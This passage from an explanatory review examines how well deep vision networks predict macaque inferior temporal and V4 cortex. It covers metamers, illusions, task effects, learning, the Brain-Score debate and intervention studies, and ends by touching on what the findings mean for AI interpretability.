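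Other networks also had trouble recognizing a network's late metamers, and they mostly did best on the ones that people recognized best. Each network therefore seems to ignore differences that matter to people and to other networks. This agrees with Mahner and colleagues' finding that features unique to one network predict IT less well than features that many networks share.

One could object that people might also have metamers that nobody else would recognize. Researchers can't check this because they can't measure and control a person's internal responses as completely as a network's. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the problem in networks, so it isn't an unavoidable part of recognizing objects. They also point out that passing the test would show little by itself. A "network" that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its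 only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph.

The experiment measured human recognition, not IT responses. IT very likely responds differently to a dog and to noise that people can't recognize, but recordings of IT responses to metamers would show how large the prediction error is. The metamers also don't contradict the success in V4, because the layers that best predict V4 are usually in the middle of a network, and metamers from those layers are often easier to recognize than those from the last layers.

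### Where an object appears to be

The usual experiments also exclude the effects of the monkey's recent experience by showing each picture briefly and in random order. But the same picture can look different depending on what the viewer saw before it. For example, after a person watches stripes drift to the right, a stationary object appears slightly to the left of its true position, an illusion called the motion aftereffect.

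In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used the illusion to test how IT represents position. They trained linear decoders to read an object's position from IT responses to pictures shown without drifting stripes. Then they showed the monkeys drifting stripes for three seconds before each picture and applied the same decoders to the new responses. In a matching experiment, 22 people clicked where they had seen the center of the object.

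Without the illusion, decoders that used ResNet-18 or VGG-16 features predicted an object's position more accurately than decoders that used the recorded IT sites. But an ordinary feedforward network always gives the same output for the same picture, so it cannot produce the aftereffect. The researchers therefore tried networks with some form of memory. In five image networks, they made the activations decline while the stripes were shown, at rates measured in IT. They also tested SlowFast, which processes video, and ConvRNN, which has feedback connections.

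They measured the aftereffect as the horizontal position after leftward stripes minus the position after rightward stripes:

| System | Average shift in degrees of visual angle |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33 |
| Macaque IT | 0.84 |
| Image networks with declining activations | Less than 0.002 |
| SlowFast | 0.019 |
| ConvRNN | −0.002 |

All the networks failed. The evidence that IT follows perception is less complete than the table suggests, because most of the shift came from rightward stripes, which moved the decoded position 0.71 degrees to the left. Leftward stripes moved it 0.14 degrees to the right, which was not statistically significant. The monkeys also didn't report what they saw, so the comparison assumes that they experience the illusion as people do.

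The researchers produced the shift in networks by fitting a linear transformation from IT responses before the stripes to those after them, then applying it to the networks' features. But they fitted the transformation to recordings that already contained the shift. This result shows that the features can express the illusion, but it doesn't show what would make a network produce it without the recordings.

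### Looking and deciding

Fide and colleagues compared the usual passive viewing with a task in which two monkeys had to tell objects apart. They recorded from 155 reliable IT sites in one animal and 109 in the other, used the same 1,320 pictures in both conditions, and tested 38 networks.

Most such networks are trained to recognize objects, so the researchers expected them to predict IT better when the monkeys were performing an object recognition task, but forward predictivity was modestly but significantly lower during the task. The conference abstract describes reverse predictivity as lower too, but the test it reports found no significant overall difference (*p* = 0.577).

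The drop in both directions was much larger between 170 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared than between 70 and 100 milliseconds. Later responses have more time to reflect feedback and other recurrent processing, which most of these networks lack. The usual IT window ends at 170 milliseconds, so it excludes the period in which the task made the most difference.

IT responses during the task also predicted more accurately which pictures the monkeys would find difficult. When the researchers transformed the networks' features using the relationship between passive and active IT responses, the networks predicted behavior better. This suggests that the task adds something useful to IT that the networks lack.

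The networks' scores fell only modestly. Fide and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are still valuable for large benchmarks because they capture the main feedforward part of the response. However, a score from passive viewing probably overstates how well a network predicts IT in an animal that is using what it sees.

### The order of the response

*The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, released in April 2026, tested whether the order in which IT activity unfolds carries information about objects. The usual practice of averaging activity over time discards this order. Two monkeys viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories while electrodes recorded mainly local field potentials, which are slow voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many cells near an electrode.

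The researchers trained several decoders to identify the category from IT activity. Guessing would give 1 percent accuracy.

| Information given to the decoder | Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average from 70 to 170 ms | Linear | 24.6% |
| Average from 70 to 170 ms | Recurrent network | 25.4% |
| 20 successive steps from 50 to 240 ms | Recurrent network | 42.5% |
| The same steps in shuffled order during training | Recurrent network | 30% |

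The recurrent decoder, which can combine information over time, had almost no advantage when it received only the average. Its accuracy rose sharply when it received the whole sequence, and much of the gain disappeared when the order was scrambled. The longer time window may account for some of the improvement, but not for the difference between the ordered and scrambled sequences. Results with spikes also favored the recurrent decoder.

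This seems to conflict with Majaj and colleagues' finding that finer time slices did not improve the match with human performance. However, they used linear readouts and much broader tests of recognition. A code can reproduce the pattern of human performance on those tests and still omit information that would help distinguish 100 categories.

The study found a rough parallel between the time course of IT and the layers of a ResNet-18, though it didn't test whether networks reproduce that time course. Activity in V4 at 46 milliseconds predicted a pattern in IT at 74 milliseconds that resembled the network's early layers. Activity in V4 at 80 milliseconds predicted a pattern in IT at 120 milliseconds that resembled the late layers. IT therefore goes through something like the network's sequence of layers within the usual averaging window, and assigning it to a single layer hides this change.

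### What learning changes

Learning is the slowest of the changes that standard benchmarks leave out. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) asked whether IT and networks change in similar ways when both learn the same task.

Three monkeys learned to distinguish eight objects, such as an elephant and a chair, from 800 training pictures. Another three received no object training. All six then viewed new pictures of the objects passively while the researchers recorded from IT. The trained monkeys' IT differed in three ways:

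- Single sites were more selective for particular objects, with the median measure of selectivity 63 percent higher.
- Different views of the same object produced more similar patterns of activity, relative to views of different objects. This measure was 41 percent higher.
- Linear classifiers could tell the objects apart more accurately, with an average d′ of 3.31 instead of 2.70.

The improvement in IT was much smaller than the improvement in behavior, so most of the learning probably took place in areas that receive signals from IT. The trained and untrained groups were made up of different animals, with only three in each, but the differences between the groups were larger than individual variation would explain. In a comparison of one monkey from each group, training had no significant effect on how well classifiers could distinguish ten other objects.

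The researchers then trained 660 copies of existing networks on the same 800 pictures, varying the starting network and learning settings and allowing all the weights to change. Of these, 208 ended up about as accurate as the trained monkeys, and 59 of those also matched the size of all three changes in IT.

Fifty-nine matches in 660 attempts would be weak evidence on their own, especially since the range that counted as a match was wide (the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in d′, 0.40 to 0.81). The next test is more convincing because it used properties that were not used to select the networks. After training, IT carried more information about an object's position and size, but not significantly more about its rotation, although the monkeys had received no reward for judging any of these. The 59 networks best predicted both this pattern and how much more closely IT activity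 would correspond to the monkeys' successes and errors on individual pictures.

Some networks therefore passed, including on changes the researchers had not used to choose them. Success rates were broadly similar for networks pretrained with and without labels, and across the three training procedures. All three procedures used gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in proportion to its effect on the error. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* (2026) notes that researchers generally consider this biologically implausible as a direct account of how the brain learns. The networks can predict how training changes IT even if the brain learns by a different rule.

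## Whether good prediction shows a shared mechanism

If a network can predict how learning changes IT without learning as the brain does, a network might also predict IT responses accurately while recognizing objects through different steps from those in a monkey's brain.

### Five claims

Researchers who call a network "like IT" may mean any of five things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What could still differ |
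|---|---|---|
| The network predicts IT responses | Neural predictivity on held-out images | Any features that the regression ignores |
| It carries the same information | Prediction in both directions with a flexible map | How easily a downstream neuron could use the information |
| It arranges pictures in the same geometry | RSA, CKA or Procrustes distance | What each neuron or unit responds to |
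| Its single units respond like single neurons | One-to-one or soft matching | The steps that produce the responses |
| It computes the responses in the same way | Changing parts of both systems and comparing the effects | Details too fine to matter for the task |

Each of the first four claims in the table is stronger than the one above it. If every unit matched one neuron in both pattern and strength of response, the geometry would match too. The same geometry guarantees the same information, which in turn guarantees good prediction under a flexible enough map. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, pixels contain everything about a picture that IT could represent, but their geometry is very different from IT's.

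Even a perfect match between units and neurons would not settle the fifth claim. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) borrow an example from Guest and Martin. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, including at times nobody has checked before, although the digital clock uses a circuit and the mechanical clock uses gears.

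### Mixing the units of a layer

A thought experiment shows how much can change while the usual score stays the same. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit *a* responds to animals, and unit *b* responds to objects on the left. An engineer replaces them with two new units:

*u* = *a* + *b*

*v* = *a* + 2*b*

Neither new unit is an animal detector, but the old signals are easy to recover, since *a* = 2*u* − *v* and *b* = *v* − *u*. In general, if *X* is the table of features and *M* any invertible matrix, the mixed features are *XM*, and

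*XW* = (*XM*)(*M*⁻¹*W*)

A regression on the new layer can therefore make every prediction that weights *W* can make from the old one. With enough pictures to fit the weights, regression without a penalty makes identical predictions from both layers for every picture, including held-out ones. A ridge penalty would usually make the predictions differ slightly, but not if *M* is a rotation, because a rotation doesn't change the size of the weights.

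If the engineer also applies *M*⁻¹ to the next layer's weights, the network gives the same answers as before, so behavioral tests can't detect the change either.

The geometry does change in this example. The distance between a picture with only *a* active and one with only *b* active falls from 1.41 to 1.00. Switching off *b* in the original network leaves the animal signal unchanged, but switching off *v* in the mixed network changes the signal from 2*u* − *v* to 2*u*, which equals 2*a* + 2*b*, and the network starts to misclassify objects on the left as animals. Recording the two networks and fitting regressions would not reveal this difference in how they fail.

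In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins point out that a linear transformation can change what share of a population responds to faces. Since IT reliably contains large groups of neurons that respond to faces, they conclude that the right map for IT must be somewhat stricter than linear. They still prefer linear maps to one-to-one matching, which they consider much too strict.

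It is also unclear how often such mixing would arise in practice. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem rules it out under certain conditions, but nobody has yet verified those conditions for IT.

### From a score to a mechanism

According to a description that Bowers and colleagues quote, Brain-Score rates networks by their similarity to "the brain's mechanisms for core object recognition". Getting from a prediction score to a statement about mechanisms takes an argument, which can be reconstructed like this:

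1. The network predicts IT responses to held-out images well.
2. Such good prediction would be unlikely unless the network's features resembled IT's.
3. Systems that have similar features and face similar task demands share mechanisms.

If all three premises are true, the network probably recognizes objects in much the way IT does. The argument doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Schrimpf and colleagues state that they don't demand that models be simple or immediately explainable, because they see no reason to expect something as complex as the brain to be either.

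### How good the prediction is

The best network of 2018 explained about 45 percent of the repeatable variance at the Majaj sites, which is far from perfect prediction. Cao and Yamins reply that perfection is the wrong standard, because one monkey doesn't predict another perfectly. They cite a correlation of about 0.7 between networks and IT, and an unpublished figure of about 0.8 between animals, and conclude that networks explain about 87 percent of what they could. They seem to have made an arithmetic error. Dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives 0.875, but that is a correlation, and it has to be squared to give the share of variance explained, which is about 77 percent. Cao and Yamins accept that the remaining gap matters, and expect that closing it may require feedback connections.

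Bowers and colleagues doubt that the scores generalize. When they wrote, Brain-Score's IT results came from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. They also cite a 2021 study in which Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam used RSA to compare networks with human brain scans. For familiar objects, only the early layers matched a brain area well, and that area was V1. For unfamiliar objects, no layer matched any area well.

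Newer recordings cover more animals and far more pictures, so the complaint about scarce data is now weaker. The complaint about generalization is still as strong, because predictions fell sharply when Madan and colleagues tested them on photographs with unusual colors or contrast. The first premise can be relied on only for pictures similar to those used to fit the map.

### Whether the wrong features could predict as well

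The second premise depends on how often networks without IT-like features also predict IT well. Suppose half of all candidate networks have such features, and 90 percent of those predict IT well. If only 10 percent of the other networks predict IT well, good prediction raises the probability that a network has IT-like features from 50 to 90 percent. If 60 percent of the others do, the probability rises only to 60 percent.

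Several results suggest that a model can predict IT responses well without sharing the cortex's mechanism. Language models that received only captions reached about three quarters of the vision networks' IT score. In tests where the target was a model with a known architecture, models with a different architecture sometimes scored higher than models with the same one.

Bowers and colleagues also describe a more deliberate demonstration. Malhotra and colleagues had added pixels to photographs so that the pixels' position gave away the category. Networks learned to use the pixels and ignore the objects, even when the clue was a single pixel that people could barely see. Dujmović and colleagues then added patches to the Majaj pictures in the same way and compared the resulting network with IT recordings from monkeys that had seen the pictures without patches. They could raise or lower the network's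 RSA score by changing where they placed the patches. When categories that evoke similar responses in IT had patches close together, the score approached that of networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures.

Neural predictivity was also vulnerable to the patches, according to results that were still unpublished in 2023. Networks trained on pictures with patches explained far more of the IT activity when the test pictures also contained patches. The arrangement of the patches made no difference to this measure, presumably because a regression requires only information about which category a patch represents.

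A patch that reveals an image's category supplies only a label, and Yamins and colleagues found that perfect knowledge of the labels predicted IT significantly worse than their network did. Labels alone therefore can't account for the best scores. But ordinary photographs also contain subtler correlations that no one added deliberately. Elephants, for example, have both a typical shape and a typical skin, so a network that represents only the skin could predict a neuron that responds to the shape.

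### Controlled experiments

To separate the effects of shape and texture, an experimenter has to vary one without the other. A well-known test uses pictures with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call them cats, while many networks classify them by texture, as elephants. Bowers and colleagues want vision models tested with experiments like this, which they contrast with "prediction-based" experiments that average over all the ways the pictures differ. They call for severe tests, which a model would very probably fail if it were wrong in a relevant way.

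*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses another example. A network classifies objects as well as people do until the experimenter swaps the positions of the parts, so that what was above is now below. People then change their answer, but the network doesn't. It had apparently learned the parts, which were enough to predict the category during training.

Brain-Score includes data from controlled experiments, but Bowers and colleagues object that it averages across the experimental conditions. One of Brain-Score's behavioral benchmarks uses a study that compared photographs with line drawings, among other changes. A network that recognized every photograph but no drawings could get the same average as one that was mediocre at both.

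The journal published replies alongside the article. *Let's move forward* (2023), a commentary from the Brain-Score community, accuses the critics of disputing the leading models without offering alternatives and of favoring a separate model for each phenomenon. It also describes plans to add more comparisons with people to the Brain-Score platform. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues emphasize that a network can make predictions for any picture, whether from a natural scene or a designed experiment. They argue that one network's failure counts against that network but does not refute the broader approach. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) find both the enthusiasm and the pessimism excessive, and want models that can explain, predict and take real images as input.

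Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that they never proposed abandoning networks, but they reject the idea that a model must handle photographs to be worth considering. Their example is JIM, a 1992 neural network that recognizes simple line drawings from an object's parts and the relations between them. JIM accounts for people's sensitivity to how parts are arranged, but Brain-Score can't evaluate it.

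The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. A network that accepts any image can be tested in any controlled experiment that uses pictures, so a platform like Brain-Score could test for shape or arrangement as easily as it tests for variance explained. But it would have to score the *effect* of each manipulation, such as how much worse a network does when the parts are swapped, and compare that effect with the one in people or in IT. Adding the same data to an average would not answer the criticism. Until such tests are routine, the second premise is the weakest part of any argument that rests on a regression score alone.

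### What a mechanistic model has to match

Even if the features match, the third premise holds only if the networks and the ventral stream face similar demands and matching features indicate a shared mechanism. Bowers and colleagues dispute that the demands are similar. Networks usually learn to classify photographs, whereas Bowers and colleagues favor the view that the ventral stream builds a description of the objects in the world and how they are arranged. People can use that description to name objects, but also to grasp them or reason about them.

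As for the link to mechanism, Cao and Yamins start from a rule that the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011. A model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to parts, activities and organization of the real mechanism, and if the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations. Critics say that networks obviously fail, since their units have no spikes and their training is biologically implausible. Cao and Yamins reply that every model leaves things out, as do experimenters who record spike counts and ignore the chemistry of the cell. They replace the demand for detail with two requirements:

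- The model must run. It has to take in new pictures and produce the behavior in question, which shows that it has kept enough detail to do the job.
- The map from the model to a brain must be of the same kind as the map from one animal's brain to another's.

Cao and Yamins apply these requirements to a seven-layer network that other researchers had trained to imitate a single neuron. It predicted the output of a detailed biophysical model of the cell very well, but it fails the requirements because its layers corresponded to nothing inside the cell. A network with one enormous layer could in principle match the behavior of a deep one, but it would also fail because it has no counterparts to V1, V4 and IT. Deep convolutional networks do better because they can be run, their early, middle and late layers predict early, middle and late visual areas, and the maps between layers and areas are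 linear, which is roughly what comparisons between animals seem to require. Cao and Yamins conclude that such networks can count as mechanistic models at the level of firing rates.

This constraint rules out many accurate predictors, but the evidence that a given network meets it consists mostly of the same regression scores. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari ask whether the features that a regression picks out play any part in how the network recognizes objects. For example, units in one layer that track brightness could help predict an IT site's responses even if the network's later layers gave those units no weight.

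### Two interventions that disagree

The standard way to find out what a part of a system does is to change it and observe what happens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats such interventions as central to mechanistic explanation in general, because describing the whole system's behavior does not show what a part contributes. Grujičić and Illari examined the two studies they knew of that had added an intervention to the comparison of vision networks with brains.

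Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design pictures that drove V4 sites beyond their normal range. Grujičić and Illari count this as progress in control, but argue that the experiment traces only the path from the picture to the neuron, so it doesn't show what the neuron's response contributes to recognition. They add that sites driven beyond their normal range may not be working as they usually do.

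Sexton and Love (2022) mapped in the opposite direction, from brain to model. They used a linear map to convert existing recordings of the brain's response to a picture into the format of one network layer, then replaced that layer's activations with the result. If the rest of the network still named the object correctly, the brain area had supplied the information that the layer normally supplies. This method tests for task-relevant signals, which an ordinary prediction score does not separate from other signals.

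All the areas of the ventral stream, including early ones, worked best when substituted for late layers. This fits poorly with the usual practice of matching V4 to a middle layer, as Bashivan and colleagues did. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the evidence still does not determine which layers correspond to which areas, and that the field has improved prediction and control without yet reaching an explanation.

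The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since success with a middle layer doesn't show that a late one would have failed. Sexton and Love also suggest that feedback from IT may carry information about object category back to V4. If so, V4 could act like a middle layer at first and contain late-layer information shortly afterward, and averaging its activity over time would mix the two.

Grujičić and Illari recommend building networks with an explicit hypothesis about which layer stands for which brain area, as in CORnet-S. Drawing on the philosophy of science, Kieval (2026) makes a related argument in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that generic networks with few theoretical constraints don't properly represent their target.

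In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues recommend that modelers state which of a network's properties they attribute to the brain, since they need not attribute all of them. A modeler might claim, for example, that IT shares a network's sequence of stages but not its learning rule or lack of feedback. Sexton and Love's result would count against that claim, while a network's failure to prefer shape over texture would count against a different one. On this view, Bowers and colleagues disagree with Cao and Yamins partly because they have different standards for explanation, one requiring a close match in causal detail and the other accepting a much more abstract match.

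### A V4 model small enough to inspect

Schrimpf and colleagues predicted that accurate models could come before understanding. The best example so far is a study of V4 that Cowley, Stan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* summarizes the study and reprints its abstract.

They began by maximizing prediction. In repeated rounds, they recorded V4 responses in macaques, trained a model on them and used the model to choose the next pictures. The final model had 60 million parameters and predicted responses more than 30 percent better than competing models. They then compressed it into models that had roughly 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and were comparably accurate.

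The compact models were small enough for the researchers to follow the calculation. Models of different neurons used similar early filters for simple features such as edges and colors. Each model then combined the filters' outputs in its own way, a step the researchers call consolidation. For one model neuron that responds to dots, they worked out how this combination produces the preference and used it to form a hypothesis about the circuit in V4.

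*Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* describes a similar structure in V1 of mice and monkeys. Two convolutional layers were enough to predict the responses. The first needed only 16 filters, but the second had to be large. The researchers could then fit a separate small model to each neuron without losing accuracy.

A small model can also make correct predictions through a different mechanism from the brain's, so the problem of the two clocks remains. But compression yields a specific mechanism to test. Checking 60 million parameters against a brain is impossible, but a physiologist can check whether a dot-selective neuron receives the inputs that the compact model requires, and block some of them to see whether the preference disappears. That experiment would provide direct evidence about the fifth claim. The published abstract describes the hypothesis as testable but reports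 no such test. It also reports strong compression for IT, but the mechanism it describes is for V4, so an equivalent account of an IT neuron is still missing.

### Shared concepts in brains and AI systems

The answer also matters to people who try to interpret AI systems by looking inside a network for signals that correspond to human concepts. Their work would be much easier if the world divided naturally into categories that any capable learner, brain or machine, would discover. AI alignment researchers call this idea the natural abstractions hypothesis.

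High IT scores are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. They show that weighted sums of a network's features can track signals that matter to a primate, so a linear readout trained to detect "animal" will probably succeed. It would succeed perfectly in the mixed layer described above, but no single unit there stands for "animal", so labeling the units one by one would give confusing results. A successful readout also doesn't show that the network uses the signal to make a decision. Showing that again requires an intervention.

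Mahner and colleagues found interpretable dimensions across many networks. These dimensions are better evidence of convergence because they predicted IT better than the networks' other dimensions, even though no brain data was used to find them. However, the networks had learned from photographs, so some of the agreement may reflect what people choose to photograph.
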